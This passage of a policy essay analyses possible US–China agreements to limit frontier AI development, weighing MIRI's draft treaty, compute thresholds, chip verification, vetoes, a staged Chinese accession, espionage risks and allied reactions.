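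The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries could join. The two powers would be the first members of its governing Executive Council, which could act only when both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the treaty's technical body.

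The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones need no approval. The upper limit is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and a thousandth of the limit in Forethought's plan. Each country would keep its AI industry, because companies could go on running the models they already have, including ones much stronger than the limit would allow. But they would have to stop building better general-purpose models, possibly for decades.

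China would gain some security from a freeze. The Washington think tank IFP estimated in 2026 that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and models about eight months ahead. A freeze would stop that lead from growing but would also preserve it, since American companies would keep the better models and more chips to run them on. The draft also restricts research into designing and making better AI chips, and a Chinese negotiator would want to know whether that covers work to catch up with TSMC.

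Equal rules would probably appeal to China. Shortly before the American and Chinese governments were due to discuss AI in September 2026, China's state broadcaster published two conditions for talks. The talks had to separate real security threats from technological competition, and any rules had to be just as effective against American companies. Observers widely took this as a signal from the government, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A common limit meets the second condition much better than a consortium in which Washington holds most of the votes.

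Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would have to give up its lead. That makes sense only for a government that fears superintelligence no matter who builds it. They thought neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

IFP describes a milder limit, in which governments would decide which kinds of automated AI research are most dangerous and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would move staff and computing power into safety work or into spreading the AI they already had. Progress could still be much faster than it is today, so the United States and China would both keep their programmes. IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead, perhaps to more than two years, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. China might reasonably suspect that an agreement on those terms was meant to keep it behind.

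### Whether each side could check the other

Neither government would accept such limits without a good chance of catching the other if it cheated. The MIRI draft relies mainly on counting chips, because frontier training needs thousands of them. Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of their top speed, they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so ignoring smaller clusters is fairly safe.

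Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At the same 40% utilization, 100,000 of them could reach the MIRI limit in seven hours and Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ in about ten months. A million could reach Forethought's limit in a month. Gathering them in secret would be hard, since 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. A higher limit gives inspectors more time to find a cheat, but it also lets both countries get closer to AGI without breaking any rules.

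A fixed limit also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to approve it. IFP thinks the factor may be at least ten, which would shorten this to two years. This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training, although research is much harder to inspect because a few people with ordinary computers could make an important discovery.

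IFP lists several ways to check how a data centre uses its chips. Power meters could help tell training from ordinary use, and inspectors could re-run a small sample of the work to see whether it matched what the owner had declared. A trusted AI could read the secret data, report only whether the owner had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these methods is mature, and by one optimistic count barely 50 people in the world work on them. Until they improve, governments would have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down.

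Some tests have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's own pilot, which re-runs computations on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is letting a government-funded team attack its equipment and publish the results, including the failures. Amodo works in this field and is naturally optimistic about it, and checking one rack is a much smaller task than checking a country's data centres.

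### Benefits without control

A consortium could instead reward China for accepting limits without giving it any say, as Forethought's plan does for countries that stop frontier training. The main benefits would be access to models, a small share of the profits and a pledge to respect China's sovereignty.

If it worked, this arrangement would let members end the race without giving up much. China would gain less, because remote access would save it only the eight months or so it needs to match each new American model, and in return it would give up the ability to build such models at all.

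China would also have to worry about losing access. The Center for American Progress notes that American export controls took Anthropic's Fable off the market for weeks.

Belfield suggests that the consortium send each finished model to a licensed operator in an allied partner's country, much as a central plant might send low-enriched uranium to power stations under IAEA inspection. This would make the partner's access harder to withdraw. Monitoring would prevent the operator from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous purposes. He does not offer this to China, where the same arrangement would put the weights within reach of the state. An older model would be safer to send, but China would have less need of it while its own labs were still running.

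Belfield also observes that many international agreements on sharing benefits look more like deals than gifts. The Convention on Biological Diversity, for example, can be seen as giving poorer countries a share of the benefits in exchange for their genetic resources. China has its restraint to offer, but this becomes less valuable as its AI programme falls behind. The members could then cut the benefits without much fear that China would start racing again.

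### A veto over a few decisions

China would have more reason to believe the members' promises if it could stop members from breaking them. It can block any decision in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but an AI project that worked this way might hardly function, since it would have to make urgent decisions about a fast-changing technology. Belfield expects most forms of joint decision-making to risk gridlock, and thinks the United States would more likely make the decisions itself and consult its partners.

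China could instead have a veto over a few decisions for which doing nothing is fairly safe. These might include releasing a model's weights, raising the training limit, and changing the rules about whose interests the AI serves. Forethought suggests a rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person, which China would presumably want to protect. If China blocked one of these decisions, the members might lose time or money, but their AI would be no more dangerous than before. Nobody should have a veto over stopping a training run or inspecting a data centre, because a deadlock would protect a country that was cheating.

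The MIRI draft requires the council to approve each special inspection of a suspicious site by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. It would be better to let an inspection go ahead unless both objected. The draft also lets the head of the technical body lower the training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both governments approve it. Keeping the lower limit until both agreed to lift it would be safer, though governments would then worry more about who headed the body.

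A legal veto would be of little use if the United States could ignore it. Forethought proposes protecting the founding members by giving them kill switches and dividing the encrypted weights among them, but giving China a part of the weights would not by itself give it a veto. With ten holders and a two-thirds rule, any seven could unlock the model, so the nine founders would never need China's part. If China's part were required, China could refuse to unlock the model after the members' hospitals and armed forces had come to depend on it. The members would accept that risk only if they needed Chinese restraint very badly.

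### Joint work on safety

The members could also work with China on safety research but exclude it from the rest of the project. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets. Each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off by accident, and neither had to rely on a promise about the future.

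They consider four ways in which joint work on AI safety could go wrong. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other national secrets, or give a rival the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a back door in shared software. They then apply these to four kinds of work:

- **Verification** research looks fairly suitable, because it mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made. A rival could still hide a back door in the tools and use it to fake compliance. Developing them in the open and paying people to find flaws would reduce this risk.
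- **Protocols**, such as common standards for reporting AI accidents, are also suitable. They mostly write down what both sides already know, though governments may try to shape them to suit their own companies.
- **Infrastructure**, such as a shared computing cluster, is riskier because a partner could use it for other purposes or tamper with it.
- **Evaluations** of what models can do are riskier too. To test whether a model could help with a cyberattack, the partners might have to reveal what they know about cyberattacks. Methods for bringing out a model's full abilities can also improve it. Asking a model to "think step by step" began as a simple instruction, and some developers now build it into their products.

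The Center for American Progress would go further and have the United States and China publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI. It argues that this research gives no lasting competitive advantage, and that the United States might benefit from publishing some of it even if China did not. Chinese labs could use it to make their models safer, including the open models that people download worldwide.

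This is a good argument for much safety research, but Bucknall and colleagues give a counterexample. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce better ones, is a safety technique that also improves performance. Governments would have to decide which discoveries to share, and would sometimes make mistakes.

Joint safety work gives China little reason to join a consortium, since China could do it from outside. American and Chinese researchers already publish more AI research together than researchers from any other two countries. Joint safety work would not end the race either, but any agreement that limited the race would need verification tools, and each government is more likely to trust tools that its own experts helped to build. IFP recommends that the two governments start by discussing which tools to use and whether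 to do the checking themselves or leave it to a third party.

### Chips as a side payment

China badly needs advanced chips and the United States largely controls who gets them, so easing the controls is an obvious inducement. IFP estimates that the United States has 50 to 100 times China's capacity to produce AI computing power. The American advantage in usable computing power is only about tenfold, because China buys some American chips legally, smuggles others, rents more abroad and has some made through intermediaries. If Washington closed these channels, its advantage could grow to well over a hundredfold and its lead in models could grow by several months.

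IFP opposes selling China more chips, partly because supplies are short and each chip sold to China is one that an American organisation cannot use. The deeper objection is that using chips as an inducement would undermine the agreement, because they would help China build the AI that the members wanted it to stop building. The reactors that Washington once offered China did not pose this problem, since they would not have helped it sell weapons technology to Pakistan.

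Members could reduce the danger by restricting the chips they supply. Large training runs need fast connections between chips, so members could supply chips with slow connections, which are good for running models but poor for training them. Scher and colleagues also suggest hardware locks that shut a chip down unless several countries keep renewing its licence. But they warn that current chips probably have security flaws an owner could exploit, so inspectors would need to be on site at first. China may not want to depend on chips its rivals can switch off, since it has ordered few even of the H200s it can buy legally.

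Chips and model access are also riskier together than separately. IFP cites an American industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models would add about seven months to the US lead. Larger models learn more from another model's answers, so more chips would let Chinese companies gain more from model access. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see the data used in medium-sized training runs and might notice copied answers. The members would therefore do well to agree on shared limits before offering China either chips or access.

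Tariff cuts or the removal of Chinese companies from sanctions lists would avoid these problems, but they would be worth much less to a government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power.

### A staged accession, step by step

In a staged accession, China would gain access gradually as inspectors confirmed its compliance. Both MIRI's and Belfield's plans already grow in phases, although only MIRI's includes China from the start. The version below combines several of their terms and assumes that a consortium of US allies exists, that China is eight months behind it, and that AGI is still some years away.

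In stage 1, which lasts six months, both sides list their large data centres and give notice of large training runs. China gets an amnesty for smuggled chips, because an honest list would otherwise require it to admit to the smuggling. The two sides move to the next stage if their intelligence agencies find no important site missing from the other's list.

In stage 2, both sides stop training models at the level of the best existing ones for a year, and inspectors check the listed sites. China also receives monthly shipments of chips for running models, delivered only to those sites.

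In stage 3, the consortium starts training again and China does not. China may use the consortium's newest models remotely and gets a veto over the short list of decisions. It keeps its chips on its own soil, under inspection.

In stage 4, China becomes a full member with access to the weights and places for its researchers in the laboratory.

| Stage | If China defects, the members hold | If the members defect, China holds |
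|---|---|---|
| 1. Disclosure | Their whole programme and lead, though China knows more about their sites | Its whole programme, though the members know where its data centres and smuggled chips are |
| 2. Equal limit | Their labs and most of the chips, less those delivered and the time lost | Its labs and the delivered chips, less the time lost |
| 3. Access for restraint | The newest weights, though China has learned from the models' answers | Its chips and staff, and a programme that has fallen far behind |
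| 4. Full membership | Their labs, but no secure lead | Whatever its researchers have learned or copied |

Stage 1 is fairly safe for both sides, but Stage 2 is riskier for China than for the members. Suppose inspectors took three months to discover a secret project that was advancing at the usual rate. If the project were China's, China would go from eight months behind to five, and if it were the members', China would fall to eleven months behind. The members' lead protects them from a mistake. China has no such lead, so it would have good reason to demand more chips or stricter inspections of American sites.

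China takes the biggest risk in Stage 3. If the members cut it off after eighteen months, it could restart its programme, but it would be about 26 months behind. One remedy would be to keep a sealed copy of a consortium model in China and replace it regularly, so that the copy was always eight months old. If the members broke the agreement, China could open the copy and start again from roughly where it had been. The members would lose little compared with the present, because China would have reached that level by itself. China's researchers would still be out of practice, and the members would need to be sure that nobody could open the copy secretly.

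The future benefits also have to be worth more than cheating. Suppose that cooperation is worth 2 to China every six months, and that China could gain 5 from a secret project before the members found out and expelled it. China should comply if three more periods remain, worth 6 in total, but cheat if only two remain, worth 4. A staged plan therefore works badly if it has a known final stage with no benefits afterwards. Belfield's project would train a new model every year or two, so China would always have another one to wait for, at least until AGI made the next model matter much less.

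Stage 4 can't be reversed in the same way, since nobody can take back weights or knowledge. The members might well prefer to stop at stage 3. China would then have a voice, access and some insurance, but it would remain eight months behind.

### Espionage

Belfield thinks that inviting adversaries into the project would create an unacceptably high risk of espionage and theft. This is probably the best argument against stage 4. IFP points out that well-resourced states can already steal model weights from AI companies, so keeping China out does not keep the weights safe. But insiders also learn which experiments failed and how the laboratory fixes its problems, and China would need that knowledge to build the next model.

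Secrets can also leak through allies. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. An international project needs strong internal security whether or not China belongs to it, and rules that kept most staff away from the weights would also make limited Chinese participation less dangerous.

Stages 1 to 3 do not give China the newest weights, but inspections could still expose secrets. Under the MIRI draft, developers of medium-sized models would have to show inspectors all their training code and data. Inspectors could not take data away, but they could remember what they had seen. IFP notes a similar trade-off in building data centres, where equipment that lets outsiders check a site can also give spies a way in.

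Belfield would rather keep China outside the project and reassure it. The project could send China edited versions of the risk assessments made before each training run and the test results before each release. He also thinks a surprise attack would be harder to organise if the United States had to persuade its allies and companies to take part. The members would give up little, and China might be less afraid of a sudden attack. However, China would still be watching its rivals build AGI and would mainly learn from the reports how far behind it was, so it would have no reason to stop racing.

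### Promises made before AGI

A promise of future benefits is hardest to believe if the members could have AGI by the time the benefits are due. By then they might no longer need anything from China, and a share of the profits would be worth only what the majority chose to pay out.

Technical safeguards would help for a while. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres, or put important equipment in third countries that could seize it if either broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues mention both as ways to discourage withdrawal. But a kill switch is useless if the members have secretly copied the model to another site, and a government with AGI might find a way to disable it. The sealed copy might also fail as a safeguard, because once the consortium had AGI, an eight-month wait could be long enough for the members to gain a permanent advantage.

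China could ask for more of its benefits early, such as chips, tariff cuts and a copy of an older model, which it could keep if the members later changed their minds. The members would then take on more of the risk, since China might accept the benefits and restart its programme.

Shared limits avoid much of the problem because neither side gets AGI while they last. China would keep its chips, researchers and ability to resume racing, so the Americans would have a continuing reason to honour the agreement. MIRI's researchers would give up some of this advantage to discourage countries from leaving. A country that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and let the others remove or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the others could sabotage or attack its facilities. It is hard to imagine the United States or China giving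 up its clusters and equipment at the other's demand, and attacking a nuclear power to enforce the terms could start the war the agreement was meant to prevent.

### What the allies would think

If the consortium were open to China, it could lose some of the support it already had. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make chips or the equipment for making them, and as Belfield notes, America's East Asian allies rely on the United States for protection against China. They might ask why they should help pay for a system that Beijing could use. Their complaint would be stronger if China received a veto and they did not.

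The MIRI draft would give allies a particularly bad deal. Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would have to follow the rules, but two other governments could change them without their consent. Scher and colleagues leave room for more countries on the council, but each new member would bring another veto. Giving allies a collective veto might be a workable compromise. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the NPT. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it follows the treaty's principles and admits its inspectors.

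Other allies might prefer a consortium open to China, particularly the European governments that already doubt Washington's exclusive AI groups. Allies would also be the easiest to attack if a race led to war. IFP recommends that the ten members of an existing network of AI institutes, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, work with China on verification and risk guidelines. Its practical reason is that American and Chinese companies both use data centres in other countries.

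The order of negotiations would matter a good deal. The Center for American Progress expects that Washington would want to consult its allies before seriously considering joint testing or regulation with Beijing. Allies who had helped write the terms for China's entry would have less reason to fear a private bargain between the two powers, though China might find them harder to accept.

### Which terms resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group's

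Countries that joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group gave up certain sales in exchange for a voice in the rules, and Washington separately offered reactors. The closest equivalent for AI would be an agreement between the United States and China on what they release or sell to others. In late August 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to discuss with China how to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The two governments could agree not to publish the weights of models above a certain level of danger, while keeping their own laboratories. China would give up more, because freely available models are central to its AI strategy and the leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed. It might want trade concessions in return, much as it did for its export controls.

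MIRI's treaty has the same structure of equal restraint and equal voice, but countries would give up far more, because it would limit what they could build for themselves as well as what they could sell. A short list of vetoes would restore part of the group's bargain inside a consortium. Joint safety work is closer to ITER, where members share results and keep their own programmes.

Giving China benefits without control would replace that bargain with terms more like those the NPT sets for states without nuclear weapons, which keep access to peaceful nuclear technology. China has never accepted such terms for itself. A staged accession would begin like the Nuclear Suppliers Group and become more like the NPT in stage 3, when China would stop its own frontier training while the consortium continued.
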